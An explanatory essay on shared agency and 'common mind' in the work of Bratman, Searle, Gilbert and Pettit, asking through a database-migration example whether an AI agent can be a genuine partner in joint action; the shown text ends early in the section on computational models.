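# Shared Agency and Common Mind in Human-AI Cooperation: What the Concepts Mean and Whether They Apply to Machines

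## How does acting together differ from acting side by side?

Two or more agents have shared agency when they act together and not merely at the same time. People exercise it when they sing a duet, hold a conversation or carry a table upstairs, and each thing they do together is a joint action. Philosophers often use small domestic examples to study it. *Collective Goals*, a paper on acting jointly, lists stock examples that include painting a house, lifting a heavy sofa and preparing a hollandaise sauce.

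Walking has become the standard example. Margaret Gilbert's *Walking Together* (1990) uses two people out for a walk as its model of a social group, and Michael Bratman's *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008) adds a third person. Two friends walk down Fifth Avenue in New York alongside a man whom Bratman calls the Stranger. All three keep roughly the same pace without colliding. The friends are walking together, and neither is walking together with the Stranger, though a film of the three might not show which two are the friends.

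People who walk together may fall into step, a tendency that *Spontaneous gait synchronisation in the wild* (2025) describes as a partial locking of their gait cycles. Falling into step is some evidence that people are walking together, but it cannot be what walking together consists in, because friends can walk together out of step and a stranger can match someone's stride by accident.

John Searle, another philosopher with an influential account of the subject, devised a case in which people's movements give no clue to whether they are acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells it. People are scattered about a park when it starts to rain, and each of them runs to a shelter in the middle. Now suppose that the same people make the same movements as members of a dance company, performing a piece set in that park. The dancers are doing something together,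 while the people escaping the rain are not. Searle concluded that the difference must be internal and that it lies in what the participants intend. The puzzle resembles an older one about a single person. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains when we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. The parallel question for joint action is what remains when we subtract what each of us did from what we did together.

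Some philosophers doubt that the difference is an inner state. Those who follow Elizabeth Anscombe understand intention through intentional action itself, not as a state of mind behind the action, so on their view it may be a mistake to look inside the dancers' heads. A separate doubt comes from harm that many people cause without intending it, such as severe environmental damage from thousands of unconnected projects. If the polluters damaged the environment *together*, then intention cannot be what distinguishes acting together. But it is far from clear that they did, because they look much more like the picnickers than like the dancers.

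Acting together also requires more than other people making a difference to what someone does. *On Gregariousness* gives the example of Saul, who goes to a café to drink his coffee alone among people who are minding their own business. The other customers make this different from drinking coffee at home, but he and they are not having coffee together.

### Intention and intentionality

To intend something is to be settled on doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates three forms of intention with a writer at a keyboard. He intends to finish an article by the end of the month, he types with the further intention of producing an opening sentence, and he types the words intentionally. The first form can exist without any action, as when someone intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book.

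Intending to do something differs from wanting to do it or believing that one will, because an intention guides further planning. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman gives the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. Because of the plan, he needs an airline ticket and no longer considers one to Paris. He can decide later how to get from the airport to her house, since plans are normally partial and people fill them in as they go. He also has no reason to reconsider the visit unless he learns something new. In contrast, a person can want to be in Boston and in Paris on the same weekend, knowing that he cannot do both, without being confused. In an example from Bratman's earlier paper, an awkward guest may believe that he will offend somebody at the party, but he does not therefore need to work out how to do it.

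Intentionality, which is often confused with intention because of the similar spelling, is a much wider notion. It is the power of a mental state to be about something. A belief about dinosaurs has it, and so does love for a fictional character, even though dinosaurs are extinct and the character never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and describes the underlying idea as a mind aimed at its objects, as a bow is aimed at a target. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, and he held that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality. Intentions have it because they are about what one means to do, but many other mental states have it too. A fear of dogs, for example, is about dogs, but someone can have it without intending to do anything that concerns them.

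The adjective "intentional" is also ambiguous. An "intentional action" is one that somebody does on purpose, while an "intentional state", in a philosophy paper, is usually any state that is about something. Writers on joint action also use two similar phrases, "shared intention" and "shared intentionality". A shared intention is whatever makes "we intend to do this" true of several people. Shared intentionality is psychologists' term for the human capacity and motivation to form joint goals, attend to things jointly and take complementary roles. Two people who have never met both have this capacity without sharing an intention.

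Words and pictures can also be about things. A sentence that conveys a speaker's thought has content, just as the thought does. This matters for machines because a log file line that reads "copy complete" is about a copy, but no one thinks the log file believes that the copy is complete.

### Theory of mind

Mental states can be about other mental states, as when one person has a view about what another believes. Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. The term comes from the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have it.

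The usual illustration is a story for small children, which the psychologist Alan Leslie (2000) tells as follows. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer correctly, the child has to take into account both that Sally wants the marble and that she falsely believes it is still in the basket. A child who considers only where the marble really is will point to the box. Leslie (1994) reports from numerous studies that children generally give the right answer by about the age of four.

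Skill at theory of mind, or working out what others think and intend, does not show that an agent is a partner, because the skill is just as useful to those who are not partners. A cook who sees that her friend wrongly thinks the oven is on can correct him. A chess player also works out what her opponent is planning, and a confidence trickster depends on knowing what his victim believes. Bratman allows that there may be creatures who are good at planning for themselves and at strategic interaction with others but lack the capacity to act together.

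### Coordination, cooperation and joint action

Everyday speech uses these terms more or less interchangeably. They come apart quite easily.

Coordination means that people fit their actions to one another's. Strangers on a crowded pavement do this well all the time. Bratman argues that acting together takes more than coordination, even in a perfected form. In that form, each person does what best serves his own ends given what the others do, and all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stranger on Fifth Avenue may meet that description just as well as the friend does.

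In a case from the lecture notes *Joint Action*, Ayesha and Ahmed each control the tilt of a table along one axis while a ball rolls on top. One wants the ball to hit a red square and the other wants it to hit a blue cross. Each knows what the other intends and uses that knowledge. They depend on each other completely and may both succeed. But they do not seem to be acting together, because each treats the other's intentions merely as constraints to work around or opportunities to exploit.

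Cooperation adds a willingness to help, or to do one's share for a result that benefits the others too. It can occur without joint action. For example, a driver who brakes to let another car into the lane cooperates with its driver, though the two are not travelling together.

Philosophers disagree about whether joint action requires cooperation. Searle thinks it does. Bratman finds it plausible that two people can share an activity even if one coerced the other into it. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, imagines Marta and José walking to the bank together, as they agreed to do, though each has secretly decided to keep them from arriving. Marta plans to start a nasty quarrel about halfway, and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert holds that they are still walking to the bank together for as long as the walk lasts. If she is right, people can act together even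 when each intends to stop the joint action before it is complete.

Bratman and Gilbert have argued for decades about what acting together is, but both start from the premise that it takes more than coordination, such as walking alongside someone without colliding. Researchers in artificial intelligence started from the same premise early on. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) wrote that joint action by a team is more than simultaneous and coordinated individual actions, because the members must also be aware of the state of the group's effort as a whole and care about it.

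### Two colleagues and a database

For example, Ruth and Karim have to move their company's customer records from an old database to a new one. Ruth rewrites the structure of the tables so that the new system will accept them, and Karim copies the data and checks that nothing is missing. When Ruth discovers that the old system stored dates in two formats, she tells Karim, and he changes his checks. Karim finishes early, sees that one of Ruth's scripts keeps failing, and stays to help her find the fault. They agree not to switch the company's applications to the new database until both are satisfied.

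An analyst in another department, whom neither Ruth nor Karim has met, runs large reports on the old database every night. The reports slow down the copying, so Karim copies in the mornings. The analyst notices that the database has become slow in the mornings and keeps running the reports at night. Like the Stranger on Fifth Avenue, the analyst stays out of the way and others do the same in return, but the analyst is not migrating the database with Ruth and Karim.

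In another version of this example, an AI agent takes Karim's place. An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a large language model, that takes many steps and uses tools to complete a task. Calling it an agent leaves open whether it has intentions. Ruth gives it access to both databases and a description of the job. It copies the tables and runs the checks. When she messages it about the two date formats, it changes the checks. It also finds the fault in her script. Before the final step, it posts, "I think we should hold off on the switch until the last check has passed."

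The two cases are much alike. The records end up in the same place, and the list of commands might match line for line. Ruth's own part hardly changes, since in both cases she plans around what her partner is doing, passes on what she finds, and relies on common ground, the information that partners take each other to share. Karim would also have written "we" in the message.

Karim was settled on getting the database moved, so he looked for ways to do it and turned down other work that would have interfered. The agent's commands and messages show the same pattern, but it is an open question whether anything in the agent amounts to being settled on the migration. It is also unclear whether the agent has states that are about the database, or whether its messages are about the database only in the way that the log line was. When it pointed out the fault in Ruth's script, it may have worked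 from a representation of what Ruth believed, or only from the text of the script. If nothing in the agent could be its half of a shared intention, then perhaps Ruth migrated the database by herself, with an unusually capable tool.

Searle's park example is less help with the office case than one might hope. The people in the park are the same in both versions and only their intentions differ, so an observer can ask them whether they are dancers and know roughly what to make of the answer. In the office, an AI agent has replaced one of the two people. Matching behaviour doesn't settle whether the agent is a partner, since the picnickers' movements matched the dancers' without making them dancers. Asking the agent is of doubtful use, because a system that has learned from what people write can produce the sentence "we are doing this together" whether or not it is true.

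The answer affects how such systems should be designed. If Ruth needs only good coordination, designers can focus on predicting what she will do and keeping out of her way, as the analyst did without ever speaking to her. If she needs a partner in a fuller sense, the system has to keep track of the whole migration and not only its own half, help when her half is in trouble, and tell her when something she cannot see puts the job at risk.

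The difference also matters for Ruth. In Gilbert's example, if José suddenly stops on the way to the bank, Marta is entitled to demand an explanation and tell him to keep walking. A passer-by might not be. Bratman attributes such entitlements less readily, and he distinguishes disappointing someone's expectation from violating her claim. Suppose the agent halts halfway through the copying, with half the customers in one database and half in the other. Ruth will be surprised. If Karim had done this, she could also have told him that he owed her better. With the agent, her prediction may only have been wrong, as when a disk fails, and any complaint may belong with the company that sold the agent or the manager who told her to rely on it.

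## What do people share when they share an intention?

Whether Ruth could have told Karim that he owed her better depends on what the two of them shared when they took on the migration. Philosophers call it a shared intention. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, illustrates the idea with a short conversation. Alice asks Ben what he is doing this afternoon, and Ben gestures towards Celia and answers that they're going shopping. If Alice took him to mean only that he and Celia each intend to go, he would correct her, because he meant that *they* intend to go.

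The correction is puzzling because an intention seems to need a mind, and Ben and Celia have separate minds. Bratman thinks they share an intention when each has ordinary intentions of the right sort about what both will do. Searle thinks each has a special kind of intention that only a sentence with "we" can express. Gilbert thinks two people can be committed together, and that this commitment makes "we intend" true of them. The lecture notes *Joint Action* sort these answers by what they change in the everyday picture of one person intending one thing. Bratman changes what the intention is about, Searle changes the kind of attitude it is, and Gilbert changes both, as well as who has the intention.

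### Bratman: ordinary intentions that interlock

Bratman starts with the roles a shared intention plays, which are to coordinate people's actions and planning and to give them a framework for bargaining. In an example from *Joint Action*, two people who share an intention to cook dinner may have to settle what to cook, but they assume they will cook it together. They also bring ingredients that go with each other's and prepare them in the right order. Bratman then looks for a set of attitudes, each held by one person, that would play these roles as long as those people plan rationally. He thinks that finding such a set would give us good reason to identify it with the shared intention.

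He claims only that his conditions are sufficient. Other psychological mechanisms might also make joint action possible, so a joint action that doesn't meet his conditions is no counterexample. But he wants to show that acting together requires nothing fundamentally new beyond individuals who can make plans and know enough about one another's minds.

Bratman's 1993 account of shared intention had three conditions. You and I share an intention to do something if each of us intends that we do it, if each intends this to happen because of both intentions and through plans that fit together, and if all of this is common knowledge. In his 2022 lecture, he expands these to five building blocks and uses the example of a trip to Boston, whose travellers we will call Nadia and Tom.

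For Bratman, two people who share an intention to travel to Boston must each intend that the two of them travel there together. It isn't enough for each to intend to go, since strangers on the same plane may intend that without thinking of each other. Bratman uses "travel together" in a thin sense that also covers those strangers, because it would be circular to explain shared agency using a sense of "together" that already meant fully acting together.

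Two cases in *Joint Action* show why such intentions are not enough. In the first, two sisters getting off a plane take revenge on a rowdy hen party behind them by blocking the aisle. In the second, two strangers on another plane happen to be blocking the aisle. Each sees that the other isn't going to move, and each intends that the two of them block it. In both cases each person intends that "we" block the aisle, but the sisters are acting together and the strangers don't seem to be.

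Bratman therefore requires the intentions to interlock, which means that each traveller intends the trip to come about partly through the other's intention to make it. In his contrasting example, Tom intends that he and Nadia go to Boston together, but plans to do so by throwing her into the trunk of his car. Bratman's lecture slides call this the "mafia sense" of going somewhere together. Even if Nadia had the same plan for Tom, so that both intended that they go, their intentions would not interlock, because neither would be relying on the other's intention.

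Nadia and Tom must also intend their subplans to mesh, meaning that all of the plans could succeed together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who each intend that they paint a house, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. They don't seem to share an intention to paint it. Happening to choose green would not be enough either if neither would have compromised had their choices differed. They must intend their plans to fit, though according to a note in the encyclopedia, Bratman does not explicitly require that the plans actually fit. If Ruth plans to switch databases on Friday but Karim plans not to finish copying until Monday, they can still share an intention to do the migration, provided each intends to resolve such clashes.

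Besides intending that their plans mesh, each person must intend that they respond to one another as they act, in ways that keep the joint activity on course. This excludes two people who agree on a perfect timetable and then follow it without regard for whether the other is running late.

The two intentions must also depend on each other to last. Other things being equal, Nadia will keep intending the trip as long as Tom does and drop it if he drops it, and likewise for Tom. Bratman calls this persistence interdependence and allows that it can have various sources. The trip might be no fun alone, each might need the other's help to board the plane, or they might have exchanged promises. A kidnapper who intends that "we" go to Boston does not meet this condition, because he would keep that intention whatever the other person decided.

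Finally, all of this has to be largely out in the open. Bratman's earlier version required common knowledge, and in the lecture he asks that each participant be able to know, from evidence, that the other conditions hold. Without this, Nadia and Tom might each secretly count on the other to come, and their plans might happen to fit, but they still couldn't plan the trip together because neither could mention it as settled.

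This account explains why partners help each other. Planning agents are under rational pressure to find means to what they intend and to avoid doing things that would prevent it. If Nadia intended only to get herself to Boston, that intention would give her no reason to help Tom with his heavy luggage. Since she intends that they both get there, partly by way of his intention, helping him is a means to her own end. She doesn't have to be kind or share his reasons for going. In the same way, members of rival parties can pass a law together, each for reasons that the other rejects.

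Helpfulness may not be essential to acting together, though. In *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency*, Fiebich summarises Kirk Ludwig's argument that someone can intentionally sing a duet with another person without being willing to help if she falters. If Ludwig is right, Bratman's conditions include a willingness to help that acting together does not require. Bratman can accept this because he offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary.

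Another worry is that few people who paint a house together think about interlocking intentions and subplans. Bratman replies that these thoughts may be tacit. A painter may consciously intend only that the two of them paint the house, while the rest shows up in his dispositions, such as saying "oh darn it!" when he notices that he has got in the other's way.

The more serious objection is that someone could meet all the conditions and still merely be using the other person. *Joint Action* keeps Bratman's 1993 conditions, except that the two people intend different outcomes. Each still intends to reach his own outcome by way of both people's intentions and plans that could all succeed together. Ayesha and Ahmed were in roughly this position when they tilted the same table towards different targets, and they did not seem to be acting together. It isn't obvious why giving them the same target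 should be enough for a shared intention. Bratman might answer that they would then have a common standard of success, which he treats as a mark of acting together, but the strangers in the aisle had one too. He would need to say that a common standard and interlocking plans are enough together, though neither is enough alone, which is plausible but which he hasn't proved.

### Can anyone intend what someone else decides?

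All of Bratman's conditions assume that one person can intend that "we" do something. David Velleman has argued that this is hard to make sense of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the problem. To intend something is to settle the question of whether to do it, so people can intend only what they take to be theirs to settle. If Nadia intends that she and Tom dine together, she takes that to be up to her. But if they are going to dine together as partners, it is partly up to Tom, so sharing the activity seems to rule out the intention that Bratman's conditions require.

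We can't avoid this problem by saying that each person intends only his or her own part. Nadia's part in a walk with Tom is to walk at a certain pace, and she can intend to do that while also intending to trip him up. If we say instead that she intends to do her part *in their acting together*, we are using the idea we set out to explain.

Velleman's own solution makes the intentions conditional. Nadia intends that they dine together if Tom intends it too, and Tom intends it if she does. Critics doubt that this settles anything, because both could just as reasonably stay at home with neither condition met.

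Bratman holds that each person can intend the whole joint activity, and he relaxes the demand that people control everything they intend. In the encyclopedia's example, someone can intend to work on his tan at the beach this afternoon as long as he can reasonably predict that it will be sunny, though he doesn't control the weather. Similarly, Nadia can intend that she and Tom dine together as long as she can reasonably predict that Tom will intend it too. Her prediction doesn't make Tom's choice any less voluntary, even if it may sound as if she is treating him like the weather. Friends predict each other's choices all the time.

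Persistence interdependence also lets Nadia influence whether she and Tom dine together, as well as predict it. In his lecture, Bratman points out that Tom will keep intending the dinner partly because she does, so she has some control over whether it happens by continuing to intend it. Tom has the same control, and each still controls their own intention.

This reply works well for a plan already under way. It is less clear how such a plan starts, because before either of them has formed the intention, neither can rely on the other's. Each can only be confident that the other *would* join in. Often that is enough, as when Nadia knows that Tom likes the restaurant, suggests it, and he says yes. When they are less sure of each other, they need some exchange before either can intend anything for both.

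### Searle: an intention that only "we" can express

Searle raises a related objection to building shared intentions from individual ones. When an American football team executes a pass play, no player can have executing the play as the entire content of his intention, because no player can execute it by himself. Bratman can resist this objection because he holds that people can intend more than their own actions, but Searle responds to the problem differently.

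In *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, Searle (2010) starts from the intuition that collective intentions are primitive, meaning that they cannot be analysed into individual intentions. "We are executing a pass play" expresses what he calls a we-intention, and a player's intention to block or run derives from it. Similarly, someone who helps push a car pushes only as part of *our* pushing it.

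His main argument is an example about a business school, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. It challenges the philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, who analysed a group member's intention in terms of ordinary intentions and beliefs. On their analysis, the member intends to do her part in something, believes that the conditions for its success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. In the example, a graduating class has studied Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, according to which people benefit everyone by pursuing their own interests. Each graduate sets out to pursue his selfish interests and thereby to do his part in helping humanity. The graduates seem to satisfy the analysis, but it is implausible that they help humanity *together*.

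Searle argues that Tuomela and Miller left out cooperation. They could not add it by saying that each graduate intends to do his part in a cooperative activity, because cooperative activity is what they were trying to explain. Searle concludes that the cooperative element must lie in the attitude itself.

The example is a much weaker objection to Bratman's account. The graduates don't intend to help humanity by way of one another's intentions, they don't try to make their plans mesh, and none of them would give up his career because a classmate had given up hers. Searle has shown that one attempt to build shared intentions out of individual ones fails, but not that every attempt must.

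Searle thinks that we-intentions are primitive, but he also insists that they exist only in individual minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls these commitments the Irreducibility Claim and the Individual Ownership Thesis, and reports that most participants in the debate accept some version of each. Searle holds the Individual Ownership Thesis because he rejects the idea of a collective consciousness that exists over and above the people involved.

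Searle's view implies that someone can have a we-intention without a partner. Suppose a man sees a woman leaning against a stalled car and comes over to help her push it, but she is actually stretching her calves before a run. On this view, he still has the intention he would express by saying "we are pushing the car". He would have it even if he were hallucinating and the street were empty. So would a brain in a vat, if someone fed it the right experiences.

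Some people find this consequence absurd, but Searle can accept it. The man is mistaken about his situation, and Searle doesn't have to say that the man shares an intention with anyone, because sharing one also takes other people who stand in the right relation to him. But Searle doesn't say what this relation is. It can't be enough for two people each to have a we-intention, since one might intend that they go to the beach this afternoon and the other that they work all day in the library. Even if both intend that they go to the beach, they may disagree about how to get there, and neither may care what the other intends.

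In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* (2022), a reply to Gilbert, Bratman notes that he and Gilbert both disagree with Searle here. They think that acting together essentially involves practical relations between the participants that go beyond common knowledge. On this view, a we-intention is at most one person's part of a shared intention.

### Gilbert: a commitment that nobody can cancel alone

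Bratman and Searle both assume that only a single human being can have an intention. Gilbert objects to this premise, which she calls the singularist assumption. Two people don't share a brain or a consciousness, but it doesn't follow that "they intend" is never literally true. She sets the assumption aside and proposes three criteria that an account of shared intention should meet.

Under Gilbert's disjunction criterion, the most surprising of these, people can share an intention to do something even if none of them personally intends to do it. In Gilbert's example, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. Early on, Ned realises that it will be too much for him and decides to go only halfway, but he doesn't tell Olive yet. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive replies that they intend to go to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive could later say, without inconsistency,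 that this was their intention at the time, even if she added that she too had privately decided to stop.

Bratman pointed out that people can make a binding agreement without intending to keep it. Gilbert accepts this and also uses it to argue for the criterion. She thinks an agreement is enough for a shared intention. If Gina suggests going to the library this afternoon and Harry says "Sure", Gina can immediately tell a third person that she and Harry intend to go. Gilbert concludes that people can share an intention without having matching personal intentions.

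Under Gilbert's concurrence criterion, each party needs the others' agreement to change a shared intention, cancel it or withdraw from it, unless they have some special understanding. She infers this from an example in which Queenie and Rom are walking to a nearby town to shop. Halfway there, Queenie announces that she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that, whereas he would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded. Special understandings are common. In her 2022 lecture, Gilbert describes Patty, who runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and walks with him for as long as it suits them both, so she can stop whenever she likes.

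Gilbert draws the obligation criterion from an earlier moment on the same road. Queenie slows down, Rom tells her to hurry or they won't get any shopping done, and she says sorry. Her apology presupposes that Rom was in a position to complain. Gilbert concludes that each party to a shared intention owes it to the others to act accordingly. She uses "owes" in a strict sense taken from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. When Rom demands that Queenie keep walking, he demands something that is already, in some sense, his. A robber can order people to hand over their money but lacks the standing to *demand* it in this sense. Standing also differs from justification. If a rebuke would cause Queenie a grave physical crisis, Rom would usually be wrong to rebuke her, though he would still have the standing.

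These criteria challenge Bratman's account in different ways. The example of Ned and Olive is a problem for anyone who thinks that a shared intention requires matching personal intentions, but Bratman no longer needs to claim that it does. The example of Queenie and Rom is a greater threat to his account, because Gilbert uses it to argue that no structure of personal intentions is sufficient for a shared intention. People can drop a personal intention whenever they like, and having one doesn't by itself give anyone else a right to the intended action. If a shared intention differs in both respects, it must include something besides personal intentions.

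Gilbert holds that people share an intention to do something if and only if they are jointly committed to intend as a body to do it. Someone who decides to go for a walk commits herself, which gives her sufficient reason to go, other things being equal. She can cancel the commitment by changing her mind. Two people make a joint commitment together, and it commits them both. To create it, each must openly express readiness to make it with the other, and these expressions must be common knowledge. The commitment is then in place, and neither can cancel it alone.

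Gilbert denies that a joint commitment is a pair of conditional commitments, in which one person says "I will if you will" and the other then meets the condition. It doesn't require an explicit agreement either. In one example, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they become jointly committed just by exchanging pleased glances and starting to work out the details.

To intend "as a body" is to emulate, as far as possible, a single body that has the intention. Sally and Tim, who share an intention to go for a walk, don't become one body, but together they can speak and act roughly as one would. Their plans therefore have to mesh. If the spare room needs one coat of paint and Sally has painted a wall, Tim shouldn't paint that wall again. Bratman lists mesh among his building blocks, while Gilbert derives it from what the parties have committed themselves to.

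An account like this easily meets her criteria. A joint commitment doesn't include personal intentions, so Ned and Olive can share an intention without them. Nobody can cancel a joint commitment alone, so Queenie needs Rom's agreement to cancel theirs. To explain obligation, Gilbert argues that the parties author the commitment together. Each has helped determine how all of them ought to behave, so each is in a position to demand that the others comply.

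Critics have challenged this last step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that joint commitment may only redescribe the obligations it is meant to explain, since Gilbert treats it as basic. Critics also suspect that the account is circular. When Gina and Harry express their readiness to each other, they seem to be doing something together, which would then seem to require its own joint commitment. Many people also find the rule that nobody may withdraw alone too strict. The philosopher Abraham Roth has suggested that each participant might have the authority to revise or drop the intention when circumstances change, and that the others would have to go along unless they thought that participant had made a mistake.

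Bratman's theory seems more parsimonious than Gilbert's because it needs no new basic ideas, but Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, questions whether it is. Gilbert also doubts it, because her account has one clause while Bratman's has several, and because she thinks we need joint commitment anyway to explain agreements and collective beliefs.

### Is obligation part of a shared intention?

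Bratman agrees that people who act together often have obligations to each other, since they may have made promises or encouraged each other to rely on what they will do. He appeals to a moral principle from Thomas Scanlon's work on promising, roughly that people should live up to the expectations they have intentionally created in others. On this view, Queenie's obligation comes from morality together with the facts of the case, and is not part of what a shared intention is.

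Gilbert replies that this misidentifies the source of the obligation, because expectations and reliance are effects of the shared intention. Rom could justify his complaint just by saying "We're on our way to the shops!", and nobody would ask him whether he had also been relying on Queenie. She adds that Scanlon's principle would show at most that Queenie is morally required to keep walking, not that Rom has a right against her.

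We can test for the obligation in a case where morality gives it no support. In one of Bratman's cases, two singers value their duets but have made it clear that neither is promising anything and that each may change her mind. Gilbert says that the singers still have obligations, but also have a side-agreement to proceed as if they didn't. This is possible, but if neither singer will act on an obligation or complain if the other breaks it, it is very hard to distinguish from having no obligation.

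Coercion is a harder case. One person threatens to blow up another's house unless he agrees to play tennis tomorrow, and the victim sincerely agrees. Bratman and Gilbert both accept that the two people may now share an intention to play. Bratman thinks the person who made the threat is not entitled to the victim's playing, while Gilbert thinks the victim owes him the game, in her sense of owing. The victim may reasonably decide not to turn up, and may think it would be wrong for the other person to rebuke him, but he is still likely to accept that the other person has the standing to do so.

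Immoral projects raise the same problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a pillager and a plunderer are raiding a village, and the plunderer slacks off while searching for loot. Bratman holds that no one can be obligated to do their share of a raid, so acting together doesn't guarantee obligations. Gilbert answers that the obligations of joint commitment are not moral ones. On her view, the pillager has the standing to demand more effort, but he ought not to demand it, and the plunderer ought not to comply if he does.

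The distinction between standing and justification lets Gilbert answer all of these cases, perhaps too easily, because whenever a rebuke seems out of place, she can say that the person had the standing to make it but wasn't justified in using it. The best independent check she provides is the comparison with a bystander, who is not obviously in a position to call José to account when he stops walking. The pillager case passes this check fairly well. The villagers can tell the plunderer to stop, but it would be strange for them, and not for the pillager, to complain that he isn't pulling his weight. The tennis case is much less convincing, because if the victim stays at home, it is hard to find anything in the other man's complaint except the threat.

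Bratman also gives a positive argument that obligations aren't needed to explain how people act together. He imagines people who have been reading Ayn Rand, a novelist who defended selfishness, and who insist that they have no obligations to one another. They can still play in a string quartet. The cellist fits her part to the viola because she intends that they play the piece by responding to one another and following meshing subplans, and because she and the others, who have similar intentions, are extraordinarily skilled. Their intentions and skill explain their playing without obligations, or even beliefs about obligations.

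In *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, Gilbert uses the Ayn Rand example against Bratman. Dee, a customer, wants to buy human-like creatures to carry a heavy table up her steps and play string quartets. The Bratman firm offers creatures whose intentions persist as long as their partners' do. But each creature can cancel its own intention, so any of them might take up Ayn Rand and quit whenever it likes. The Gilbert firm's creatures understand that none of them can cancel a joint commitment alone, and that the others may rebuke any that fail to conform. Dee finds these creatures more reliable and buys them.

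Dee's choice is good evidence that joint commitments would be useful, but weaker evidence that people have made one whenever they act together. Bratman's creatures are also steadier than Dee fears, since planning agents are under rational pressure not to reconsider their plans without new information. Still, this pressure comes from inside each creature, so one that gave in to a whim would only be irrational, whereas Gilbert wants an account on which it would also wrong the others.

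In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman argues that our everyday idea combines a rough understanding of what acting together is with a rough understanding of what people who act together normally owe each other. He thinks Gilbert has worked out the second understanding in detail and then treated it as part of the first. In his example, Marta and José agree to walk to the bank together, but each secretly plans to sabotage the trip. Their agreement may give them obligations, though Bratman thinks the norm behind those obligations would need a defense. But neither intends that they reach the bank, and what they do intend will tend to disrupt their coordination. If this counts as having a collective goal, then a collective goal doesn't explain coordinated action the way an intention does.

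Gilbert's partial answer is that a collective goal is motivating in its own right, as when "We are storming the Bastille" explains why someone is rushing forward. Marta and José do walk half the distance, and perhaps each does so because they are supposed to be walking to the bank. Bratman can reply that each is then moved by a belief about an obligation or a wish to keep up appearances, which are ordinary attitudes of individuals.

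Gilbert and Bratman still disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Gilbert wants to know what people mean when they talk about doing things together, and many people do talk like Rom. Bratman wants a model of what makes the actions fit together, and for that purpose the quartet is strong evidence that obligations aren't required. Ruth might need both answers. Bratman's would explain why the migration stayed on course while she and Karim worked on it, and Gilbert's would explain why she could complain to Karim if he left it half done.

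The table sets out what each account requires of someone who shares an intention.

| | Bratman | Searle | Gilbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must each participant have or do? | Intend that they do it, by way of both intentions, mutual responsiveness and meshing subplans | Have a we-intention, which is primitive | Openly express readiness to be jointly committed |
| What must hold between participants? | The intentions depend on each other to persist, and the conditions are largely in the open | Searle doesn't say | Common knowledge that all have expressed readiness |
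| Must each personally intend the outcome? | Yes | Yes, as something "we" will do | No |
| Could someone meet the requirement without a partner? | No | Yes, for the we-intention itself | No |
| Can a participant withdraw alone? | Yes, though it may be irrational or wrong | Searle doesn't say | Not without fault, unless there is a special understanding |
| Does each owe the others their part? | Often, for moral reasons | Not part of the account | Always, though not as a moral requirement |

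## What is a common mind?

Bratman and Gilbert disagree about what a shared intention is, but both think it must be openly known among the people who share it. Some writers say that partners whose intentions are known to each other in this way have a common mind. Hardly anyone who uses the phrase means that the partners literally share one mind. The phrase has at least three senses, and evidence for a common mind in one sense may not be evidence for it in another.

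### Pettit: thinking depends on other people

One use of the phrase "common mind" concerns how a single person is able to think. In *The Common Mind*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (1993) concludes that a person's capacity to think depends on interaction with others. He means that it depends on interaction in something like the way being a sister depends on having a sibling, not just that children learn to think from their parents.

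His argument starts from a problem about rules that Wittgenstein raised. Thinking that two records are duplicates means applying a concept, which works like a rule for classifying any number of new cases. Suppose Ruth shows Karim five pairs of customer records and tells him they are duplicates. The pairs fit the rule "both records describe the same customer". If nobody entered any of them on a Sunday, they also fit the rule "both records describe the same customer, unless somebody entered one on a Sunday". Endless other rules fit these five pairs but differ on how to classify the next one. What makes it true that Karim is following one of these rules and not another? Ruth could define "duplicate" for him, but he also learned the words in her definition from a limited number of examples.

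Karim's rule can't be whatever he is inclined to say about the next pair, because then he could never make a mistake, and it must be possible to break a rule.

Pettit keeps the inclination and adds a way to correct it. The five examples leave Karim inclined to judge new cases in a particular way. When his verdict differs from Ruth's, or from his own the day before, they assume something interfered and look for it, rather than concluding that they were using different rules. Perhaps Karim was tired, or half of the record was off his screen. The rule he is following is the one his inclination would fit if there were no such obstacles. On this account, Karim can make mistakes, and Ruth's disagreement helps settle what counts as one.

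One objection is that Karim might manage without Ruth by comparing his verdicts with his own earlier ones. The best reply is that such private thought would not be open to other people as human thought is. Ruth can tell which rule Karim is following because both of them treat a disagreement as a reason to look again. This reply narrows the conclusion, since a solitary thinker remains possible and only the kind of thought people can share is shown to depend on other people.

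None of this creates a group mind. Karim and Ruth each do their own thinking, and Pettit, whose position is named "holistic individualism", denies that the social connection compromises individuals' autonomy. "Common" describes the kind of mind each of them has, so two chess opponents have common minds just as much as two partners do. Pettit also distinguishes thinking subjects from other intentional systems, natural and artificial, so on his view a machine could have states about customer records without being a thinker.

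### A fifth mind for two people

AI researchers have used "common mind" as the name for one part of a computer model. *Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos* (Fan, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses video of two people to estimate what each believes about the objects in the room.

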